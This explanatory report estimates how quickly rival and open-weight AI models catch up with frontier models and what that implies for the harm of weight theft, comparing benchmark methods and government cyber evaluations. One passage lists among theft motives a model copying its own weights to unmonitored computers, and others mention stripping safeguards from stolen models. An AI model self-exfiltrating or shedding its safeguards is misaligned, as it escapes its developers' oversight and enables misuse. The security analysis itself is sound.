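# How fast rivals catch up with frontier AI models, and what that implies about the cost of a model theft

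## Why does the harm of a model theft depend on how fast rivals catch up?

A model theft is the copying of an AI model's weights without the developer's consent. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Security specialists worry most about frontier models, which RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. Building such a model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and years of research. The loss from a theft can be smaller than the cost of development, because competitors bring out models of similar ability without stealing anything, often within a year and sometimes within a few months. A thief gains only the part of the developer's lead that it would not have closed anyway, so the harm depends on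 how fast that thief was already catching up.

### What a copy contains

A neural network passes data through layers of small processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is called a weight. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong, over billions or trillions of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further stage, post-training, tunes the result for particular uses such as mathematics or programming. Researchers measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold at which the EU AI Act starts to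 treat a model as potentially dangerous. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

To reproduce a frontier model independently, a developer needs the chips, the data and the algorithmic improvements. RAND argues that an attacker who has the weights needs only two more things: computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture (the plan by which the layers fit together). In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. An engineer can remember the architecture, and an attacker might even infer it from the structure of the weights.

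Developers now get much of a model's ability by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a thief has to pay for that computing too. Ord argues that if this kind of scaling outgrows the scaling of training, running a stolen model as widely as people use the leading models would cost far more than its developer spent on training it.

The weights also leave out the training data, the code that ran the training, and what the researchers learned from failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen know-how. Weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while know-how lets a thief with enough compute, data and engineers build further models. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone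 who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Someone who steals only the weights gets one good model without the know-how to build its successor, though access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

Some models are not worth stealing because their developers let anyone download the weights. Nobody can recall the weights of these open-weight models once they are published, and RAND sees no further value in guarding particular copies. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Others can still copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the distiller does not break into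 the developer's systems or download the weights.

### What the thief would have had anyway

Suppose a laboratory releases a new model and a rival is on course to have an equally good one in six months. On the day of the release, thieves copy the weights for the rival, whose engineers need one month to put the copy to use. The rival now has the capability after one month instead of six, a gain of five months.

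A rival six months from building its own model does not gain the years of work behind the one it steals, because it has already done most of that work itself, has read about it, or would finish it in those six months. If the rival were six weeks away, stealing the same file would gain it about two weeks. If it were nowhere near a comparable model, the gain could run to years.

The six months are a baseline for what the rival would have achieved, and when, without the theft. Regulators already have to subtract the same kind of baseline when they assess open-weight releases, which differ from thefts mainly in who gets the copy. Bengio and colleagues describe the "marginal risk" of a release as how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

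A rival that steals a model could save money as well as time by cancelling its own training run, though a laboratory that also wants the next model would probably go on training. The saving in money also shrinks over time. Ord values a stolen model at what it would cost to train one of the same level, and estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after.

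*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of the baseline. Each actor waits a random time until it can use an "adequate substitute" for the restricted model, which it may get by several routes, including its own development, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, or a competitor's release. The wait ends when the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success per month, their rates add up, so an actor with two routes that would each take twelve months on average waits six months on average. Commey also counts theft as a route, which makes sense for studying what secrecy achieves, but a baseline for measuring the harm of a theft has to exclude it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a single published idea can speed up several routes at once.

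Whether a model is an adequate substitute depends on the task. Commey notes that a model might be good enough for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion without human help. A rival can therefore be one month behind for one purpose and a year behind for another, and a single figure for the lag will hide that difference.

### Three followers with different baselines

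A rival frontier laboratory has its own chips, data and research staff, and probably has its next model in training at the time of the theft. The benefit of stolen weights has to be measured against that next model, so a rival laboratory has less time to gain from them than any other thief. It might well prefer to steal know-how, although that also goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for the time until an insight is out of date or someone else finds it, and say that this can be weeks for some innovations and years for others.

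For a government that steals a model for its national industry, the baseline is the best model that any developer in the country can supply. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 still trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot also says that K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the company's own claims hold, a stolen copy of either American model would have given China no advantage on that task but some on others. The government would also need chips to run the copy, and a country short of them would gain less than the difference in ability suggests.

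Then there are actors that train no large models at all, such as criminal groups, small companies and most governments. They wait for open-weight releases. For them the baseline is the distance between open and closed models, and several groups have measured it:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that it estimates from many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
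- On hacking and other cyber skills the gap looks longer. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open model.

Those figures measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open model is now. A thief would want to know when someone will publish a model as good as today's best, which the figures don't measure. They also depend on developers continuing to publish. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing weights tomorrow, Chinese industry would be as far behind as before, but a criminal group in another country could wait indefinitely for such a model.

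Commey has a formula for how unequal the gains are. Let q be the usefulness of a model to an actor and λ the rate at which substitutes reach that actor, so that 1/λ is the average wait in years. Receiving the weights today then adds, at a date t years from now, an expected capability of

q · e^(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the actor would still have had no substitute by then. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey sets λ at 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years for a substitute. The chance that they still lack one after a year is e^(−0.95), or 39 per cent. For ordinary defenders, with λ at 0.70, the chance is 50 per cent. For opportunistic attackers, Commey considers a λ near zero, which makes the gain nearly all of q. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. The rate near zero looks too low for general capabilities as long as open models follow within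 four months or so, but it would fit a world where nobody published weights any more.

The harm also depends on who ends up with the model, since a thief may share it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls theft by a rival superpower concerning, but holds that the public release of a model capable of helping to build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse, because terrorists could then use it. The superpower would have had a comparable model fairly soon anyway, whereas a terrorist group that trains no models might have waited much longer.

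### The claim that stolen weights are worth little

If rivals catch up quickly, stolen weights should be worth little. Banerjee makes this argument in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, as part of a list of possible motives for a theft. He says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is more useful as a clear statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

Most of the motives look weak to Banerjee. A state that sold access to a stolen model could not compete on price with a developer that has far more chips. It would also learn little about how to do AI research, because the weights reveal little beyond the architecture, although he suspects that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. A thief might sell the model to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that the weights would add much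 if open-weight models are only "a couple months behind". He also lists misuse after removing the safeguards, publication for ideological reasons, and theft by the model itself, which might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the stakes much higher, warning that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". It argues that the weights are the end product of the whole investment, and that a thief bypasses the research behind them. That is true, but the size of the developer's investment does not show how far behind the thief was. A theft can save years if the thief is years behind and has no open model to use instead. It cannot save years for a laboratory that is six months behind, unless the stolen model also speeds up the laboratory's later work.

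Banerjee's argument also has gaps. The measured lag is already longer than a couple of months, and on cyber skills it is perhaps three times that long. Even a short lead could be valuable. Five months with the world's best hacking model, with its safeguards removed, might be enough to do serious damage before defenders have anything comparable. Past catch-up times can test his claim that followers arrive soon, but estimating how much harm could be done before they arrive requires evidence about what people do with the models.

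Banerjee makes one large exception, for a model that its developer has not released. He imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much, which Banerjee thinks would make it much easier to leapfrog the leader. Taken at face value, five months at that speed would produce twenty-five months of ordinary research, so the usual subtraction would badly understate the gain. Without such an effect on research, he thinks an unreleased model may not be so valuable to steal either. The factor of five is invented, and a thief with fewer chips for running the model and testing its ideas might gain much less from it than OpenAI would.

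## How is a catch-up lag measured, and why do estimates disagree?

A catch-up lag is the time between the day a model first reaches some level of ability and the day a follower's model matches it. Release dates are public, so the hard part is deciding when two models are equally capable. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, but two models rarely have the same strengths across all of them. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put open-weight models about three to ten months behind the closed frontier. Much of that range comes from how people chose their tests and dates.

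### Timing one score at a time

For each benchmark, the threshold method sets thresholds at regular scores, say every five percentage points. The lag at 40 per cent, for example, is the time between the first closed model passing that score and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview (12 September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (20 January 2025) form such a pair on several benchmarks, 4.3 months apart. Researchers then average the lags across all thresholds and benchmarks.

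Few benchmarks test every model, though. If nobody tested the open model that would have passed 40 per cent first, the measured lag comes out too long, because it ends only when a later open model passes. So a person or a language model has to judge for each lag whether a missing model would have changed the result. Scores also vary by chance from run to run, and the first model past a threshold is often one that had a good run. This favours whichever side has more models in the test, which is usually the closed side.

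Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such clocks, the threshold method produced two quite different estimates in 2026. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

### One capability per model

Benchmarks also become outdated. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring all past models with one set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was built. The best models of 2026 get nearly everything right on some older tests, so those tests can't separate them.

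The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If enough students sit overlapping sets of papers, a statistician can work out both how able each student is and how hard each paper is, even though no student sat them all. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how this carries over to AI. Each model has one capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope s, which shows how sharply scores rise around that point. In symbols:

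expected score = σ(s · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a simpler relative of this model to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It treats every single task as an exam question and leaves out the slope, so the chance that model i solves task j is

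p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

with θ for the model's capability and δ for the task's difficulty. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and converts the result to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

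Measuring a lag also requires converting capability scores into months. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates was that day's lag, and Epoch's four-month estimate is the average across all days.

The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch refitted the whole index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and used a generous test, counting an open model as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six, using the same models and scores.

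The choice of comparison model matters about as much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch's data, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag can correctly be given as either more than eight months, counting from the release of GPT-5, which it had passed, or five months, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not.

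### Fitting trend lines

New models arrive weeks or months apart, and a trend line smooths out the jumps between them. The analyst fits one curve through the leader's best models and another through the follower's, then reads the lag as the horizontal distance between the curves. scaling01 prefers this method because it rounds the lag neither up nor down, and because the slopes show how fast each side is moving. But the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and a model that has made a real jump over its predecessors will look further behind than it is.

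CAISI also fitted lines and estimated that the American frontier was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. It separately found that V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's figure therefore doesn't depend on the choice of one convenient comparison model.

The software foundation Mozilla fitted curves to a different kind of score, from the research nonprofit METR. METR rates models by how long humans take to do the tasks that the models complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind on that measure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's.

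### Looking back and looking forward

The estimates so far are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag matters for a theft, because it is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. It can only be forecast until the follower gets there.

Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some index and gains 16 points a year. Then it stood at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will need eight months to get to where the leader is now. At steady speeds:

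backward-looking lag = gap ÷ leader's speed

forward-looking lag = gap ÷ follower's speed

The two are equal only if both sides improve equally fast.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match it. The trend line for all leading Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, a lag of eleven months, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. The lag is 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend and 8.8 on Z.ai's. All three are well above the backward-looking lag of four to six months that scaling01 found for the best Chinese model of July 2026. The forecast is shaky because Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so scaling01 converted its score from Anthropic's own version of the index. It still shows how much the two lags can differ, and the backward-looking figure may be much too small to use in a calculation about theft.

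Averaging past lags can also understate the true lag, because it leaves out levels that no follower has matched yet. For example, a leader might reach a new level in January, March, May, July and September, and a follower might match each of the first three after four months. At the end of September, the completed lags average four months, but the July and September levels are still unmatched. If the follower takes ten months to match each of those, the average across all five levels is 6.4 months.

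Statisticians call lags that haven't ended yet censored observations. Leaving them out biases the estimates most for recent models. A closed model released last month has a measured lag only if an open model matched it within a month. A chart that plots each lag by the closed model's release date will therefore show lags shrinking towards zero at its right-hand edge, whatever the true trend. Plotting by the open model's release date removes this false trend, because the chart then shows how old each gap was when it closed. It still can't show when the remaining gaps will close.

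Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 had a version of this problem. Epoch measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed frontiers only over the range of scores that both had reached, which excluded any level above the best open model. The headline figure was three months, or 3.5 in the method note, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The May 2026 estimate of four months falls within that interval. The two estimates also cover different periods (January 2023 to October 2025, and the first five months of 2026). The increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the lag changed.

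### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Several newer measurements look only at hacking. The UK figure of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months internally, for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, uses a version of the ECI that covers only cyber tests. CAISI returned to the question with another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest count, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), measures in days how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

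| Estimate | What it compares | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models since 2023 | ECI, distance between frontiers | 3 (3.5 in the method note) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI, day by day | 4 (6 on the strict test) |
| Count over 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models | Thresholds | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
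| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Item response model, trend lines | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | Item response model, nearest match | about 6 overall, about 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | Nearest closed model | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 (trend lines: 6.1) |
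| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models | Trend lines on METR's task lengths | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models on photos of furniture assembly | One benchmark | about 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | Days since the frontier had the same score | 3.1; 5.8 |

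The lag for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release in mid-June 2026 and the releases of earlier models with similar capabilities. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar on cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six. That may owe as much to the choice of tests as to any progress between April and June. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. But the two Chinese models scored nearly the same on most of the tests they shared: 74 and 75 per cent on a science test, 74 and 75 on a public software benchmark, and 44 and 42 on a private one. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking challenges. CAISI's July results also included no test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

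### Kimi K3 on several yardsticks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its own results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those three models were one to seven weeks old, so K3 had almost caught up on these benchmarks, which Moonshot chose itself. Twenty-four of the 35 covered vision or work as an agent (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools), and none covered hacking, biology or long documents.

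K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On this index, scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, matching the 37 and 49 days since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 launched. The best single estimate was 1.5 months, while trend lines gave 2.9 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, which does not account for how hard each test is. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness.

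K3 scored 155.5 on a preliminary ECI that scaling01 calculated from the first results by Epoch and Moonshot. That placed it near GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The lag based on the trend lines was 6.1 months. Models with K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index usually have an ECI of about 158, so K3 did somewhat worse on Epoch's mix of tests than that score suggested, though the difference was within the margin of error. One weak spot was mathematics, where K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch keeps mostly private.

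The widest gap appeared in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to build an attack from it. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

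UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these scores into months. For running arbitrary code, nobody could have, because K3 had not reached even the first rung, so under the threshold method the lag was still growing. The evidence is also limited, because K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and the American models ran without their outer safeguards, which ordinary users cannot switch off. Still, a criminal group that wanted working browser exploits in July 2026 would have found K3 a poor substitute for a stolen frontier model, whatever K3's rank on Artificial Analysis.

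### Why the estimates differ

Some developers deliberately train towards public tests, while others let the questions get into their training data or train on very similar tasks. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's wider set of tests, some of them private, put it level with GPT-5, so the choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag from two months to eight.

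Software engineering offers a cleaner comparison, because CAISI has both a public and a private test for it. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, whose tasks CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The gap is 14 points wider on PortBench, but this is weak evidence of training to the public test, because PortBench spreads strong models further apart. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by only 2 points on the public test and by 18 on PortBench, and Anthropic training to the test is an unlikely explanation for that. Measuring the gap in months instead of points removes most of this effect, so the threshold figures (four to six months on public tests, eight to ten on private ones) are better evidence that public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

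Those figures have two problems, and both make the private lag look longer than it is. Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to much of FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its reasoning puzzles to the developers' servers to test closed models. If closed developers benefited from this, their models passed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

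Hosting can also lower an open model's score. People who own a private test don't want to send it to a Chinese developer's servers, so they rent the model from an outside company that promises to store nothing. These companies sometimes run the model with small, hard-to-notice faults that lower its scores. Settings can lower scores too. GLM-5.2 lost 5 to 10 per cent on CAISI's mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of open models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

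The measured lag also depends on the domain tested. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the long attacks less because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

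The lag also depends on the user's hardware, and for someone with only one machine it is longer than any figure in the table. Comparisons usually run open models at full size on rented servers. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's largest processors. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below.

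Release dates only approximate the dates on which models became usable. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. American laboratories also test for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the real lag. Followers also have their models in house before release, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the two delays, which nobody outside the laboratories knows. Some closed models are never released, and the ECI covers only models with enough public scores. If a thief took a model while its developer was still testing it, the lead would run from the day the weights were ready, and every lag measured from a release date would be too short.

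### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro was one of the longest, and it came from an American government office judging a Chinese product. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the office "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows no widening gap. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which users called the evaluation a "hit piece" and attacked CAISI's use of tests that outsiders cannot see.

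CAISI has reasonable answers to some of this. It says it chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did worst. It ran the model on hardware it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, to rule out a faulty installation. It also published results that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and was cheaper to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

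The objections about weighting are harder to answer. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79, is the only abstract-reasoning test in CAISI's results table. With the five domains weighted equally, it may account for as much as a fifth of the overall result. A user who wants a model for programming has no reason to weight puzzles that heavily. V4 Pro's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically. Reproducing a score on GPQA Diamond, a question-and-answer test, does little to show that V4 Pro was working properly on the long agent tasks, where it fell furthest behind. CAISI ran every model on those tasks with the same generic agent software and a fixed token budget, which seems fair but could hurt a model whose developer had tuned it for a different setup.

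CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2 is the best reply to the charge of bias. CAISI found the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, as AISI had on its short tasks, and CAISI's overall estimate of a six-month lag equals Epoch's on the strict test. An office that wanted to make Chinese models look bad is unlikely to have published either result. However, CAISI and AISI work together, so their agreement is not fully independent, and outsiders can't check PortBench unless CAISI gives up the secrecy that makes it useful.

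## How long did rivals take to match GPT-4?

Anthropic matched GPT-4 about a year after its release, and the first Chinese and open-weight models at that level followed two to five months later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so rivals caught up between about 19 months and almost two years after training ended.

### The first matches

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to Cloutier and colleagues, it had finished training the model 218 days earlier, which puts the end of training in early August 2022. ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, still ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. In the ECI table that Epoch AI published with a comparison of American and Chinese models, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 116.6.

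For the rest of 2023, rivals were still catching up with GPT-3.5. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) scores 119.1 and Claude 2.1 (November) scores slightly less. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scores 113.5. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, reached 117.3 in November.

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and said it beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which would make the lag just under nine months. The best-known result was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Google gave Ultra 90 per cent and GPT-4 86.4. But Google had sampled 32 worked answers per question for Ultra, while GPT-4's score came from a single answer after five examples. With the simpler method, Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, below GPT-4. Outsiders could not use Ultra until February 2024. It was probably close to GPT-4, but the claim that it was better depended on Google's own tests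 and how Google ran them.

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* dates the change of lead to February, probably because the model's version name includes the date 29 February. Opus scores 126.6 on the ECI, only 0.8 points above GPT-4, and their uncertainty ranges are almost the same. Other tests are stronger evidence that Opus had caught up. On the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, Epoch AI measured 48 per cent for Opus and 33 per cent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced two weeks before Opus, scores much higher on the ECI (132.3), but that score is based on versions from May and September 2024, so it doesn't show what Google had in February.

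The Chinese search company Baidu claimed to have matched GPT-4 before Google made the same claim. On 17 October 2023 its chief executive, Robin Li, said Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, launched GLM-4 in January 2024, and its developers later said it performed close to GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI's update of November 2023) and Claude 3 Opus. A later version of GLM-4 scored 36 per cent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the original GPT-4 but well below Turbo's 43 and Opus's 48.

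DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, is a better candidate for the first Chinese match. It scored 42 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 125.5 on the ECI, 0.2 points below GPT-4. Epoch AI treats ECI scores within one point of each other as equal, so it counts V2 as the first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level. The 14-month gap is the longest between the two countries in Epoch's data, which start in 2023. V2 would not count if the Chinese model had to score higher than GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B clearly did so in September 2024, with 129.3, which would make the lag at most 18 months.

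The open-weight model usually credited with matching GPT-4 is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024. Time reported in November 2024 that Epoch estimated it had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also credits Llama 3.1 405B with matching GPT-4, based on tests of old and new models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code.

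But DeepSeek-V2 was also an open-weight model, so on the ECI it was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, two and a half months before Llama. Epoch introduced the ECI only after the comparison that Time reported. V2's score is a near-tie with GPT-4's, within a wide margin of error, while Llama's score of 127.8 is two points above GPT-4's. The open-weight lag was about 14 months if V2's near-tie counts as a match, and about 16 months if it doesn't.

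### Counting from the end of training

| First match | Date | Months after GPT-4's release | Months after the end of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (US, closed) | 4 March 2024 | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (China, open-weight) | 7 May 2024 | 13.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (US, open-weight) | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | 23.5 |

The last column is too long for a rival laboratory, because followers also hold their models for a while before release. If a follower held its model for h months, the lag between the two finished models is

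lag between releases + 7.2 − h

If Anthropic held Opus for three months before releasing it, for example, it was about 16 months behind OpenAI. The lag is 11.7 months only if Anthropic held Opus for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

Someone who trains no models and waits for open weights can't use Llama until Meta publishes it, so the full 23.5 months applies to them. A theft of GPT-4 in August 2022 could have put such a person almost two years ahead, compared with 16 months for a theft on release day. But the thief would have had some work to do first, because a copy taken in August would have lacked the post-training that made GPT-4 a helpful assistant. OpenAI spent part of the seven months before release on post-training and safety testing.

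### A year at the top of the index

GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. According to Epoch AI, o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder reports that the median leader since GPT-4 has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

The length of a lead differs from a catch-up lag because a developer can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one. If OpenAI had released a much stronger model in September 2023, GPT-4 would have led for only six months, but Anthropic would still have needed a year to match it. Instead, Cloutier and colleagues say, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and its successor GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores only 1.5 points higher on the ECI than the March 2023 GPT-4. OpenAI's choice of what to build helped keep GPT-4 at the top, but it cannot explain why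 rivals took a year to reach a level that barely rose.

### Did rivals lack the hardware?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate is rough because OpenAI has published so little. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had used about an eighth as much compute as GPT-4. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released four months after GPT-4, used about a twenty-sixth as much.

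Other developers reached 10²⁵ FLOP within a few months of each other. Inflection, an American start-up, announced Inflection-2 in November 2023. Gemini Ultra followed in December, GLM-4 in January, Mistral Large from the French start-up Mistral in February, and Claude 3 Opus in March. The first accepted match for GPT-4 came from this group, as one would expect if a shortage of hardware had held rivals back. By June 2025, Epoch had counted 33 models at this scale from 12 developers, with eight of the models from OpenAI. For many of them, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

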